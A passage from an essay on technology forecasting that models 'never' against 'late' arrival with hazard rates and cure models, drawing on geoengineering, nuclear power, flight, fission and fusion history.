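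With a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, the cumulative hazard H grows by 1 every 50 years and has no limit. The chance that the technology has still not arrived is 37% after 50 years and 14% after 100, and it shrinks towards zero. If the rate instead starts at 2% and falls smoothly, halving every 50 years, H can never exceed 0.02 × 50 / ln 2, or about 1.44. The chance that the technology ever arrives is then 1 − exp(−1.44), or about 76%. This leaves a 24% chance that it never arrives, even though it could arrive in any year.

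Whether arrival is certain depends on how fast the rate falls. A rate of 1/(50 + t), where t is the number of years from now, also starts at 2% and reaches 1% after 50 years, but then takes another 100 years to halve again. The sum of the rates over all years grows without limit, so the technology is certain to arrive eventually.

| Years from now | Constant 2% | 1/(50 + t) | 2%, halving every 50 years |
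|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 86% | 67% | 66% |
| 200 | 98% | 80% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 76% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 76% |

The two falling rates give almost the same forecast for the next century, so a forecaster with a short record could not tell which applied. Bostrom makes the same mathematical point about a civilisation that repeatedly rises and collapses. If it has some chance of escaping the pattern in each cycle, it will eventually escape, unless that chance falls to zero fast enough.

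### Extinction and slower research

Efforts to develop technology would end if humanity died out. In a shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom collects some estimates of that risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%. The astronomer Martin Rees thought the odds of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even. If the annual risk is constant, these estimates work out to about 0.07% and 0.7% a year.

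If two events each have a constant rate, the chance that one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of both rates. Lars's technology arrives at a rate of about 0.33% a year, so its chance of coming before extinction is about 82% on Leslie's figure and 32% on Rees's. For a technology with a rate of 2% a year, the chances are 97% and 74%. Extinction is therefore much more likely to prevent slow technologies than fast ones, and Lars can't assign exactly zero probability to his technology never arriving.

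Both estimates are more than 20 years old, and Bostrom suspects that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. The risk may not be constant either. Bostrom suggests that the next few centuries could be a critical phase, after which civilisation might last a very long time. If Rees's risk applied for one century and then vanished, Lars's technology would have a 57% chance of arriving instead of 32%. A collapse from which people recovered would only delay the technology.

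Research could also continue but achieve less and less. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity by dividing economic productivity growth by research effort. American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress had continued mainly because the number of researchers kept growing.

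Later work disputes the explanation. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average ability of researchers falls as a larger share of workers goes into research. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher rose. The link between patents and growth was fairly stable, and growth had weakened for reasons unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but these findings weaken the case for inferring a shortage of ideas from slow growth.

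Suppose, though, that ideas are getting harder to find, that research effort stops growing, and that a technology's hazard rate falls in step with research output. If a 2% rate halved every 13 years, the technology would have only a 31% chance of ever arriving. But Bloom and colleagues think research gets harder because people find the easier ideas first. If so, the difficulty should rise more slowly once discovery slows down. In a simple model where research productivity initially falls by 5% a year, the hazard rate drops to half after 20 years, a third after 40 and a quarter after 60. The sum of the yearly hazard rates then grows without limit, so the technology does arrive in the end, though its chance of arriving is only 51% after a century and 79% after 1,000 years. On that model, slower research supports timescale doubt but not the claim that the technology will never arrive. If the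 number of researchers shrinks by a steady percentage each year, however, the sum is finite and the technology might never arrive.

### Technologies that people choose not to build

Restraint can keep a technology from ever arriving only if it holds everywhere. Bostrom observes in the shorter chapter that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept growing and eventually gained enough advantage to invade it or force it to reform. He adds that a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, would face no such competitor.

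AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines the nearly worldwide restraint on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by releasing particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country had attempted it.

Until 2006, a taboo against geoengineering research kept scientists to one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers also attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither took place, because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering and environmental groups campaigned against specific projects. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological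 temptations project*, notes that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but the evidence is missing because they have stopped the experiments.

The temptation was probably smaller than the trillions in total benefit would imply, because no single actor would receive most of it. AI Impacts estimates a large country's net gain at around $10 billion a year. A coastal city could build levees for the same cost or less. For Korzekwa, this uncertainty about who stood to gain is the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show strong resistance to temptation.

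The restraint also seems to be weakening. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day summit in Reykjavik that drew more than 250 people, only a few years after hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of the field. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the start-up has raised $75 million and hopes to sell to governments. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate, so the first large deployment would probably need the backing of governments. Governments still lack a basis for deciding whether to back it. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that, six decades after the first papers, nobody knows whether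 the world could ever use the method responsibly. The case is good evidence that restraint can delay a technology for decades, but it is too early to conclude that the technology will never arrive.

A companion study with the same title, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares how countries have treated nuclear power. France uses it to generate about 70% of its electricity. In the United States, increasingly strict safety rules raised costs so much that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts estimates that under different rules, Americans could replace coal with nuclear power for a fifth of their electricity, saving $16 billion and avoiding about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. Replacing natural gas instead would save little money and about 2,000 lives a year.

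Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Closing half of them caused 1,100 additional deaths a year and added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, while the reduction in waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 1990 Italy had shut all four of its plants. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. The Italian cabinet has since approved a draft law that could bring nuclear power back, Coda Story reports.

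The nuclear case supports the conclusion that governments can decide whether their own countries use a technology, which is narrower than AI Impacts' conclusion that technological development is not inevitable. Nuclear power had already been developed, and France still had it even though other countries rejected it. But limiting the use of a technology can hold back later versions of it. Korzekwa notes that nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition interrupted that progress.

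The bans in Sandberg's wider survey have a mixed record, and none was completely effective. Canada prohibited margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, and the American government tried and failed to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s. Bans on human reproductive cloning and blinding laser weapons have worked better. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

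These conditions can change. Equipment that is large and expensive today may be cheap in a century, so an effective ban may become unenforceable. A ban's yearly risk of failure also accumulates. A worldwide ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a ban to last for ever, its yearly risk of failure would have to fall quickly towards zero. This might happen under a very stable political system supported by mass surveillance, which Bostrom describes as one possible future. Lack of demand could last longer than a ban, since nobody has to enforce it.

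### Technologies overtaken by better ones

Inventors may lose interest in a feasible device because something else does the job better. Petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary, as Sandberg notes, and relays, vacuum tubes and transistors have all served as switches in computers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction among its plausible but uninvestigated cases. Aeroplanes and ordinary excavation may have left little reason to pursue either.

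Such cases do not refute Bostrom's conjecture, because it concerns capabilities rather than particular ways of achieving them. People can cross the Atlantic by air without a fleet of passenger airships. Charles Babbage designed mechanical calculating machines from the 1820s onwards, and engineers had completed most of one by 1991, long after electronic computers had provided the capability he wanted and made his machine obsolete.

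But the more broadly Bostrom defines a capability in this defence, the more likely it is that some technology will provide it, and the less the conjecture helps to predict whether a particular design will arrive. A forecaster could reasonably think that fast travel between continents will almost certainly arrive eventually but that a passenger rocket service probably never will, and an investor in the rocket company needs the second estimate.

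### What "eventually" implies about "soon"

In his shorter chapter, Bostrom asks people who doubt radical technologies whether their scepticism is "really about ultimate feasibility or merely about timescales". He asks whether people would fail to develop a difficult technology even in 50 years, or 200, or 10,000. These questions are a good way to find out whether someone who says "never" only means "not soon". But a sceptic who accepts that a technology will arrive within 10,000 years has conceded very little about the next 50. If the hazard rate is constant, 99% confidence that it will arrive within 10,000 years implies only about a 2% chance that it will arrive in the next 50.

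A technology that may never arrive can be more likely to arrive soon than one that is certain to arrive eventually. The technology whose 2% hazard rate halves every 50 years has a 51% chance of arriving in the next 50 years. Lars is certain, before allowing for extinction, that his technology will arrive eventually, but he gives it only a 15% chance of arriving in that time.

Sandberg calls some technologies "sleeping beauties" because people know about them for a long time before anyone makes the necessary investment. His example is semaphore, a system for sending visual signals over long distances. So even when every step towards a technology is known and attainable, it may be hard to tell when people will take those steps. Chalmers's premise that the brain is a machine would be just as true if learning to simulate cells and brains took 10,000 years, so he had to estimate how quickly scientists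 could do it before he could put a timescale on machine intelligence.

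## How "never" and "late" fit into one forecast

Many forecasters hold both doubts to some degree. Someone may think a technology is probably feasible, allow a 30% chance that it is not, and be unsure of the date if it is. A single formula covers all of this. The chance that the technology has not arrived by time t is

q + (1 − q)S(t),

where q is the probability of never and S(t) is the chance that people are still waiting at time t if the technology is feasible. The formula assumes that S(t) eventually falls to zero. Anyone who thinks that people might never build a feasible technology can add that chance to q.

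With a constant hazard rate h, S(t) equals exp(−ht). If q is 30% and the hazard rate is 2% a year, the chance of no arrival is 56% after 50 years and 39% after 100, and it never falls below 30%.

Medical statisticians call this a mixture cure model and use it for patients who may never relapse. The cured share of patients corresponds to q, and S(t) describes how long the others go before relapsing. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time*, trace the model to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. One reason to use it is that a treatment may cure more patients or may only delay relapse in those it does not cure. Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues (2024), in *A multiple imputation approach to distinguish curative from life-prolonging effects*, let different factors affect the two parts of the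 formula, so that an analyst can estimate each effect separately. A technology forecaster can likewise let a prototype affect q and a larger budget affect S(t).

### What years of failure show

Imagine 1,000 technologies that look alike to a forecaster, of which 300 are impossible and 700 are feasible. If the feasible ones have a hazard rate of 2% a year, about 173 of them will still be missing after 70 years, along with all 300 impossible ones. The forecaster should then give a missing technology a 300 in 473 chance of being impossible, or about 63%. If the hazard rate is only 0.2% a year, about 609 of the feasible ones will still be missing, and the chance is 300 in 909, or 33%.

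In general, after t years without success, the probability of never rises from q to

q / (q + (1 − q)S(t)).

| Years without success | Probability of never, if the expected hazard was 2% a year | Probability of never, if the expected hazard was 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 39% | 31% |
| 70 | 63% | 33% |
| 150 | 90% | 37% |
| 300 | 99% | 44% |

Failure so far is strong evidence of impossibility only for people who expected early success. Someone who predicted a breakthrough within a few decades should, after 70 years without one, be much more doubtful that it is possible. The same 70 years should barely change the view of someone who always expected to wait for centuries.

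Doctors make the same calculation when they decide how long a patient must stay well to be called cured. Boussari and colleagues, cited by Silva-Resende and colleagues, define the "time to cure" as the point at which a surviving patient has a 95% chance of belonging to the cured group. The technology in the table would reach a 95% chance of never arriving after about 190 years of failure at the higher hazard rate, or about 1,900 years at the lower one.

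Forecasters are usually unsure of the hazard rate too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that the technology will never work, 35% that it is feasible with a hazard rate of 2% a year, and 35% that it is feasible with a rate of 0.2%. After 70 years without success, the probability of the fast option falls to about 12%, while the slow option and never rise to about 44% and 43%. The failures count mostly against the fast option and do little to settle whether the technology is slow or impossible.

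The calculation also goes wrong if the forecaster gives late dates no probability. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) describes an agent who divides belief between a list of possible dates and "never". Each failure removes a date from the list, and once the last date has passed, the agent must be certain that success will never come. If the technology hasn't arrived by 2101, a forecaster who said "if this is possible, we will have it by 2100" must also conclude that it never will, however close engineers have come.

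### The letter in the desk

As failures accumulate, the chance of ever succeeding falls, but the chance of succeeding at the next attempt may rise. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this with a search for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely to hold it. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing.

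The easiest solution is to imagine two extra, locked drawers, as Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* also does. Each real drawer has a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the two locked drawers account for the 20% chance that it is somewhere else. After k drawers turn out to be empty, 10 − k equally likely places remain, 8 − k of them in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − k)/(10 − k), which falls with every empty drawer. The chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − k), which rises.

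Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time. With each failed attempt, she becomes less likely to find the item in the next drawer she opens, and it becomes less likely that the item is in any of the drawers.

| Failed attempts | Careful search: letter in the desk | Careful search: letter in the next drawer | Forgetful search: letter in the desk | Forgetful search: letter in the next drawer |
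|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

The forgetful search has a constant hazard rate, like the technologies in the earlier table. The careful search is a better model of a field with a short list of distinct approaches, as when a laboratory tests a fixed set of compounds. Researchers there can reasonably become both more hopeful about the next test and less hopeful about the whole project.

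In a 2011 forum exchange, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, one participant asked whether the continued absence of advanced AI should at some point start to lower the forecast for the following decade. It should, for anyone who gives some probability to never and thinks arrival is most likely in a particular period. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving in the next 25 years, 35% in the 25 years after that, 20% in the third such period, 5% in the fourth, and a 30% chance of never arriving. As each period passes without it, the forecast for the next 25 years goes from 10% to 39%, then 36%, then 14%. The probability of never rises throughout, from 30% to 33%, then 55%, then 86%.

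People find this kind of reasoning hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two problems each, one about the desk and one about waiting for a late bus that may have stopped running. One problem asked about success overall and the other about the next drawer or the next five minutes. The overall chance fell in 35 students' answers and the next chance rose in 27 students' answers, but only 12 students had both. None of the students who had to give numbers got all three right. In about two-thirds of the answers, students held one of the two chances constant, including one who wrote that the probability of the letter being in the desk was "80%, and that's it!"

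The researchers then added a drawing of the two locked drawers to the problem. In one survey, 18 of 54 people gave correct numbers. In another, with 109 people, 48 were right about the desk and 73 about the next drawer. None of them then solved the bus problem, although it has the same structure. The drawing evidently helped people solve the drawer problem, but they didn't learn a method they could use elsewhere. This is a reason to write down the formula when forecasting a technology, since people relying on intuition are likely to keep either the long-run or the short-run chance fixed.

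An online edition of the chapter quotes a forecast by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) that uses the forgetful version. In their model, a yearly toss of a coin with unknown bias decides whether human-level AI arrives. If the annual chance were 10%, 56 years without success would have had a probability of only 0.3%, so the record was strong evidence against that rate. But it barely helped to distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million. They offered the model only as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. A real annual chance can rise quickly when methods improve.

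### Why the record may not separate "never" from "very late"

A doctor can estimate the cured share by following many patients until nobody has relapsed for a long time. The curve showing the share of patients still well is then flat, and its height is the estimate. The study must last longer than the longest time an uncured patient could take to relapse, a condition statisticians call sufficient follow-up. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that without it, cured patients and patients who will relapse later are "observationally indistinguishable".

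They illustrate the problem with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years. The full curve is flat for more than a year at the end, but if the analyst discards everything after the first year, the curve is still falling and doesn't show where it will level off. A flat stretch can also mislead. Silva-Resende and colleagues note that late relapses may happen after the study ends, in which case the estimated cured share is often too high. Othus and colleagues analysed six cancer trials at two dates each. The early estimates of average survival sometimes differed considerably from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

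The same thing can happen with technologies. Suppose a historian follows a large group of proposed technologies and considers two explanations of the record. In the first, 30% will never arrive and the rest have a hazard rate of 2% a year. In the second, all will arrive, with a hazard rate of about 1.17% a year.

| Years of follow-up | Arrived, if 30% never will | Arrived, if all will |
|---|---|---|
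| 25 | 28% | 25% |
| 50 | 44% | 44% |
| 100 | 61% | 69% |
| 200 | 69% | 90% |

With 100 technologies in the group, chance variation would hide the differences for the first 50 years. The historian would need a much longer record to tell whether any of the missing technologies were impossible.

Some analysts avoid the problem by asking only whether the event happens within a fixed period. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability* (2026) counts a patient as cured if the event has not happened by a chosen time horizon. This is sensible for a decision with a deadline, but "cured" then also includes patients who relapse later. A technology forecaster who uses this definition with a horizon of 2100 is estimating the chance of "not by 2100" and should not call it the chance of "never".

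Mathematical conjectures offer a real record of this kind. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) covers 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been settled. A constant hazard rate of about 1% a year fitted the data reasonably well, but so did several other patterns. The list probably left out many conjectures that were settled quickly, and the number of mathematicians grew throughout the period. Hisano and Sornette also assumed that every conjecture would eventually be settled. With so few cases and such uneven data, they could easily have missed a modest share that never will be.

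Hisano and Sornette also estimated a 41% chance that someone would solve the P versus NP problem, a famous question about the limits of computation, by 2024. A constant rate of 1% a year gives the same figure for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But the problem was still unsolved in 2012, and the same rate gives only 11% for the remaining 12 years. They say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, which would raise the 11%. Even so, a forecast made in 2012 should count only the chance of a solution after that date.

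Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). An observer who started with a 30% chance that nobody would ever prove it, and otherwise expected a hazard rate of 1% a year, would have raised that chance to 69% by 2026. In November of that year, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. The observer's arithmetic was correct, but it assumed the same chance of a proof each year, even though most of those years were evidence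 about mathematicians working without such tools.

### Evidence that does not depend on waiting

Forecasters have no curve to watch for a single technology. They can observe that it has not arrived yet, but they can learn more from what happens before it arrives.

Fusion power, for example, has made progress that would not appear in a yearly record of whether a commercial plant existed, because every entry would be "no". The Lawson criterion sets a threshold for how hot and dense a fusion fuel must be, and how long it must stay together, to release more energy than it absorbs. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiled the values that experiments had reached over several decades, and *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) added a chart of energy gain by date. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility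 in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light.

The result removed any serious doubt that a laboratory could get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in. It left more room for doubt about power plants, because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Wurzel and Hsu call the criterion only one of many equally important factors in whether fusion becomes commercially viable.

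How far progress should lower q depends on where the sceptic thinks the obstacle lies. Suppose a forecaster with q at 30% thinks steady progress has an 80% chance if the technology is feasible and a 20% chance if it is not. Seeing such progress lowers q to about 10%. But if the suspected obstacle is close to the final threshold, early progress might have a 70% chance even if the technology is not feasible, and seeing it lowers q only to about 27%.

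This is the main issue in *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (Hagar, 2026), which discusses error correction in quantum computers. Optimists assume that the fall in errors measured at code distances 3 to 7 will continue to distance 30. Hagar proposes measuring how much power it takes to cut the error rate by each further factor of ten. The standard theory implies that this amount stays almost flat, while he suspects that calibration, cooling and the computing needed to interpret errors could make it climb. He acknowledges that the optimists have some support from a 15-hour test in which Google's team recalibrated its machine three times, yet the rate of error suppression held steady. One of his two proposed measurements needs only existing hardware and a power meter. A rising power curve would be better evidence that large machines are too expensive than that they are impossible, but forecasters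 would learn more from either a rising or a flat curve than from another year of waiting.

A sceptic can also help by predicting an obstacle that should be visible now. Kalai describes a test of his conjecture about correlated errors that needs only three qubits. Experimenters would prepare two of them in 16 known combinations of states, apply an operation that links them through the third, and reconstruct the noise from the results. If joint errors are as rare as standard theory predicts, that would be evidence against the conjecture, at least for that device.

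An impossibility proof can move q the most, but how far depends on how confident the forecaster is in its premises. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of the premises and would otherwise have kept q at 30%. The proof raises q to 93%, because there is still a 30% chance of "never" in the 10% of cases where the premises are false.

### When a search should stop

Failure is also hard to interpret when nobody knows how difficult the problem is, because even a valid approach can fail on a hard problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who tries approaches that may be valid or flawed, on a problem that may be easy or hard. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a serious attempt with a valid approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% if it is hard. After one failure,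 the chance that the approach was valid drops to 33%. If a second approach also fails, the chance that the first was valid rises to 38%, because the problem now seems more likely to be hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach. This is why Wu's researcher sometimes returns to abandoned approaches, which there would never be a reason to do if the difficulty were known.

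In standard economic models of research, it is eventually best to give up on a project that keeps failing. In *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023), for example, a project is either good or bad, a bad one never produces a breakthrough, and researchers become more pessimistic as their efforts fail. If effort is costly, the chance of success eventually becomes too small to justify more of it.

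*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It begins with malaria. After Alphonse Laveran discovered in 1880 that a parasite causes the disease, researchers could look for its route of transmission in soil, water or animals, and some of these searches were much cheaper than others. In 1897 Ronald Ross showed that mosquitoes carry it. In the paper's model, an innovation is feasible with probability p, and if it is, exactly one of a continuous range of projects will produce it. Each project is equally likely to be the right one, but their costs differ and have no upper limit, so the researcher tries the cheapest first.

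The argument adds dollar values to the desk-drawer problem. If there are 100 projects, a 70% chance that one of them works and a prize worth $1 billion, the first project has a 0.7% chance of success and is worth up to $7 million. After 50 failures, the chance that any project works falls to 54%, but the chance for each remaining project rises to 1.08%, so each is worth up to $10.8 million.

Suppose the researcher planned to stop after a project that was only just worth its cost. If that project failed, each remaining project would be slightly more likely to succeed, so one that cost slightly more would now be worth trying. The same reasoning applies after every failure. Benkert and Letina prove that if any search is worthwhile, the best plan is to continue until it succeeds. The innovation is impossible with probability 1 − p, in which case the search never ends.

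However, the researcher never tries every project, because some cost more than they could ever be worth. In the example, even the last project on the list would be worth only about $23 million. The amount of searching therefore shrinks towards zero, and the researcher may never find a feasible innovation because the project that would produce it is too expensive.

The result assumes there is always another project that costs only slightly more than the last. If the next real option is a new particle accelerator, the price may jump by more than the increase in hope can justify. The model also leaves out the fixed cost of keeping a search open, such as laboratory rent, which would eventually exceed the value of a tiny amount of research. But Benkert and Letina reasonably warn funders that a long run of failures does not by itself show that researchers are being stubborn. A forecaster can also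 infer little about q from the survival of a research field, since a small, persistent effort can be rational even when success has become unlikely.

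## What past doubts were about and how past forecasts fared

Anyone choosing a probability that a technology will never arrive, or a hazard rate for its arrival, can look at how earlier doubts turned out. Eminent people doubted powered flight and nuclear energy shortly before both arrived, and others promised fusion power, which has still not arrived. In the original documents, some of the doubters made narrower claims than the famous quotations suggest.

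### Powered flight

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a machine able to carry even one person through the air would require "some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that flight becomes harder as machines get larger. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to support twice as much. Newcomb reckoned that the larger engine would deliver more than four times the power but less than eight times. He concluded that the first successful machine would be the work of a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

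The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that both machines have the same shape and fly at the same speed. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster. It then needs about 11 times the power of the smaller one, but an engineer can overcome this handicap with a lighter engine or better wings. A newspaper summary of Newcomb's later article *The Prospects for Flying* presented the rule as a law of nature, although it included the condition that the builder enlarges the machine without changing its model.

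Newcomb had in mind a metal that, in a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, so the missing property was mainly stiffness. Wilbur and Orville Wright got their stiffness from structure instead, by stretching cloth over wooden ribs and bracing two wings, one above the other, with struts and wires. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Their machine had about 47 square metres of wing, roughly an eighth of the area of Newcomb's sheet, and a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower.

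Some of the evidence against Newcomb was available when he wrote. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-powered model weighing about 11 kilograms for roughly a kilometre. Newcomb also thought that a flying machine would fall like a wounded bird if its engine stopped. In October 1903 he asked how a pilot could ever slow down and land without dropping (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). But the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides without an engine in the 1890s, before a crash killed him. Tilting the wings upwards helps a pilot land by increasing both lift at low speed and air resistance.

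Newcomb doubted that existing means could make long flights practicable, but he did not say that people would never fly. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his claim to have shown that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" would be enough. Today in Science History reproduces a line from the October 1903 article in which he called it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than any bird. His doubt about existing means was still wrong, because the Wrights used materials and fuel that were already known, including wood, cloth, wire and petrol.

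Wilbur Wright's doubt was about when people would fly. In a speech in Paris in 1908, he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Their glider that summer had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. They then built a wind tunnel, found errors in the tables and flew in 1903. The recollection may not be exact, because in legal testimony in 1912 Wilbur remembered predicting that people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. In both versions he thought flight was possible but was far too pessimistic about the date, although he knew more about the subject than almost anyone.

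### Is "a million years" a date?

The New York Times editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* appeared on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-sized machine slid off its launching track into the Potomac River and 69 days before the Wrights flew. The editorial reasoned that if a bird with rudimentary wings took a thousand years to evolve to fly well, and a bird with no wings took ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might manage it in one to ten million years. Its only reason for assuming that engineers would be a thousand times slower was that living things assist their own development while machines are passive.

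Taken literally, this is a timescale doubt. But if the chance of arrival is the same every year and the average wait is a million years, the chance of arrival within a century is only 0.01%, which is practically the same as never for someone planning over a lifetime. The editorial also ended by advising that the effort be spent on something else, which is the advice someone who believed in "never" would give.

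The reasons given are more informative than the number of years. The writer said that somebody would first have to eliminate drawbacks such as "the existing relation between weight and strength" in materials. Waiting does not change that relation, so this part of the argument is about feasibility, and the millions of years are mostly a joke. The comparison with evolution is an argument about time, but a poor one, because engineers do not have to wait for new generations. In late 1901, for example, the Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in about two months. With any such forecast, it helps to ask whether faster progress would have changed the number. If it would not have, the forecast is a doubt about feasibility, even though it gives a date.

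A strong belief that something is impossible also makes people slow to accept that it has happened. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, nearly everyone in the United States was reluctant to believe reports of the Wrights' flights, partly because scientists such as Newcomb had explained why flight was impossible. Their mistake was relying so heavily on Newcomb's argument, since the reluctance was rational for anyone who accepted his conclusion. Suppose a reader thought there was one chance in 10,000 that two bicycle mechanics had flown, and a 1% chance that newspapers would print such a story if they had not. After reading the story, the reader should still think there was only about a 1% chance that they had flown.

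### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Measurements supported the remark. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in Rutherford's laboratory by firing protons at them. Each reaction released about 17 million electronvolts, many times the energy of the proton that caused it. But even at 500,000 electronvolts, only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction. The beam therefore used about three million times as much energy as the reactions released.

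The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, thought of a way round the problem while walking through London. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself, without a beam to keep it going. Szilard applied for patents in 1934 and spent years looking for a suitable element. By December 1938 he was so discouraged that he told the British Admiralty it no longer needed to keep one of the patents secret. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found the evidence that neutrons split uranium.

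Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi was unsure whether splitting uranium released enough spare neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, a question of feasibility that an experiment could answer. Within weeks, groups in New York and Paris found that each split nucleus released about two or more neutrons. Fermi later led the team that started the first reactor, in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

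Rutherford was right about the method he knew, since nobody generates power by firing protons at lithium. But he wrongly extended his conclusion to every transformation of atoms, including reactions that nobody had discovered. Szilard had failed for years and by December 1938 had more reason than ever to give up, but he was proved right within weeks. His case shows that a fruitless search can mean little when one discovery would change the odds.

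### Fusion power

At a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to release fusion energy "in a controlled manner within the next two decades". Seventy-one years later, no commercial fusion power plant exists. The National Ignition Facility's result of December 2022 came 47 years after Bhabha's deadline, and it produced far less energy than the lasers used in electricity. In 2024 the team building ITER, a large international experiment in France, said it expected to start running the machine on deuterium and tritium, the full fusion fuel, in 2039.

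Bhabha was right within three years on the loosest reading, because physicists at Los Alamos produced small amounts of fusion in 1958 in a laboratory device called Scylla. But he also said that the discovery would solve the world's energy problems for good, so he evidently meant a source of power. The wording of a forecast can change when it counts as having come true by decades, so anyone who scores old forecasts has to decide what the forecaster meant.

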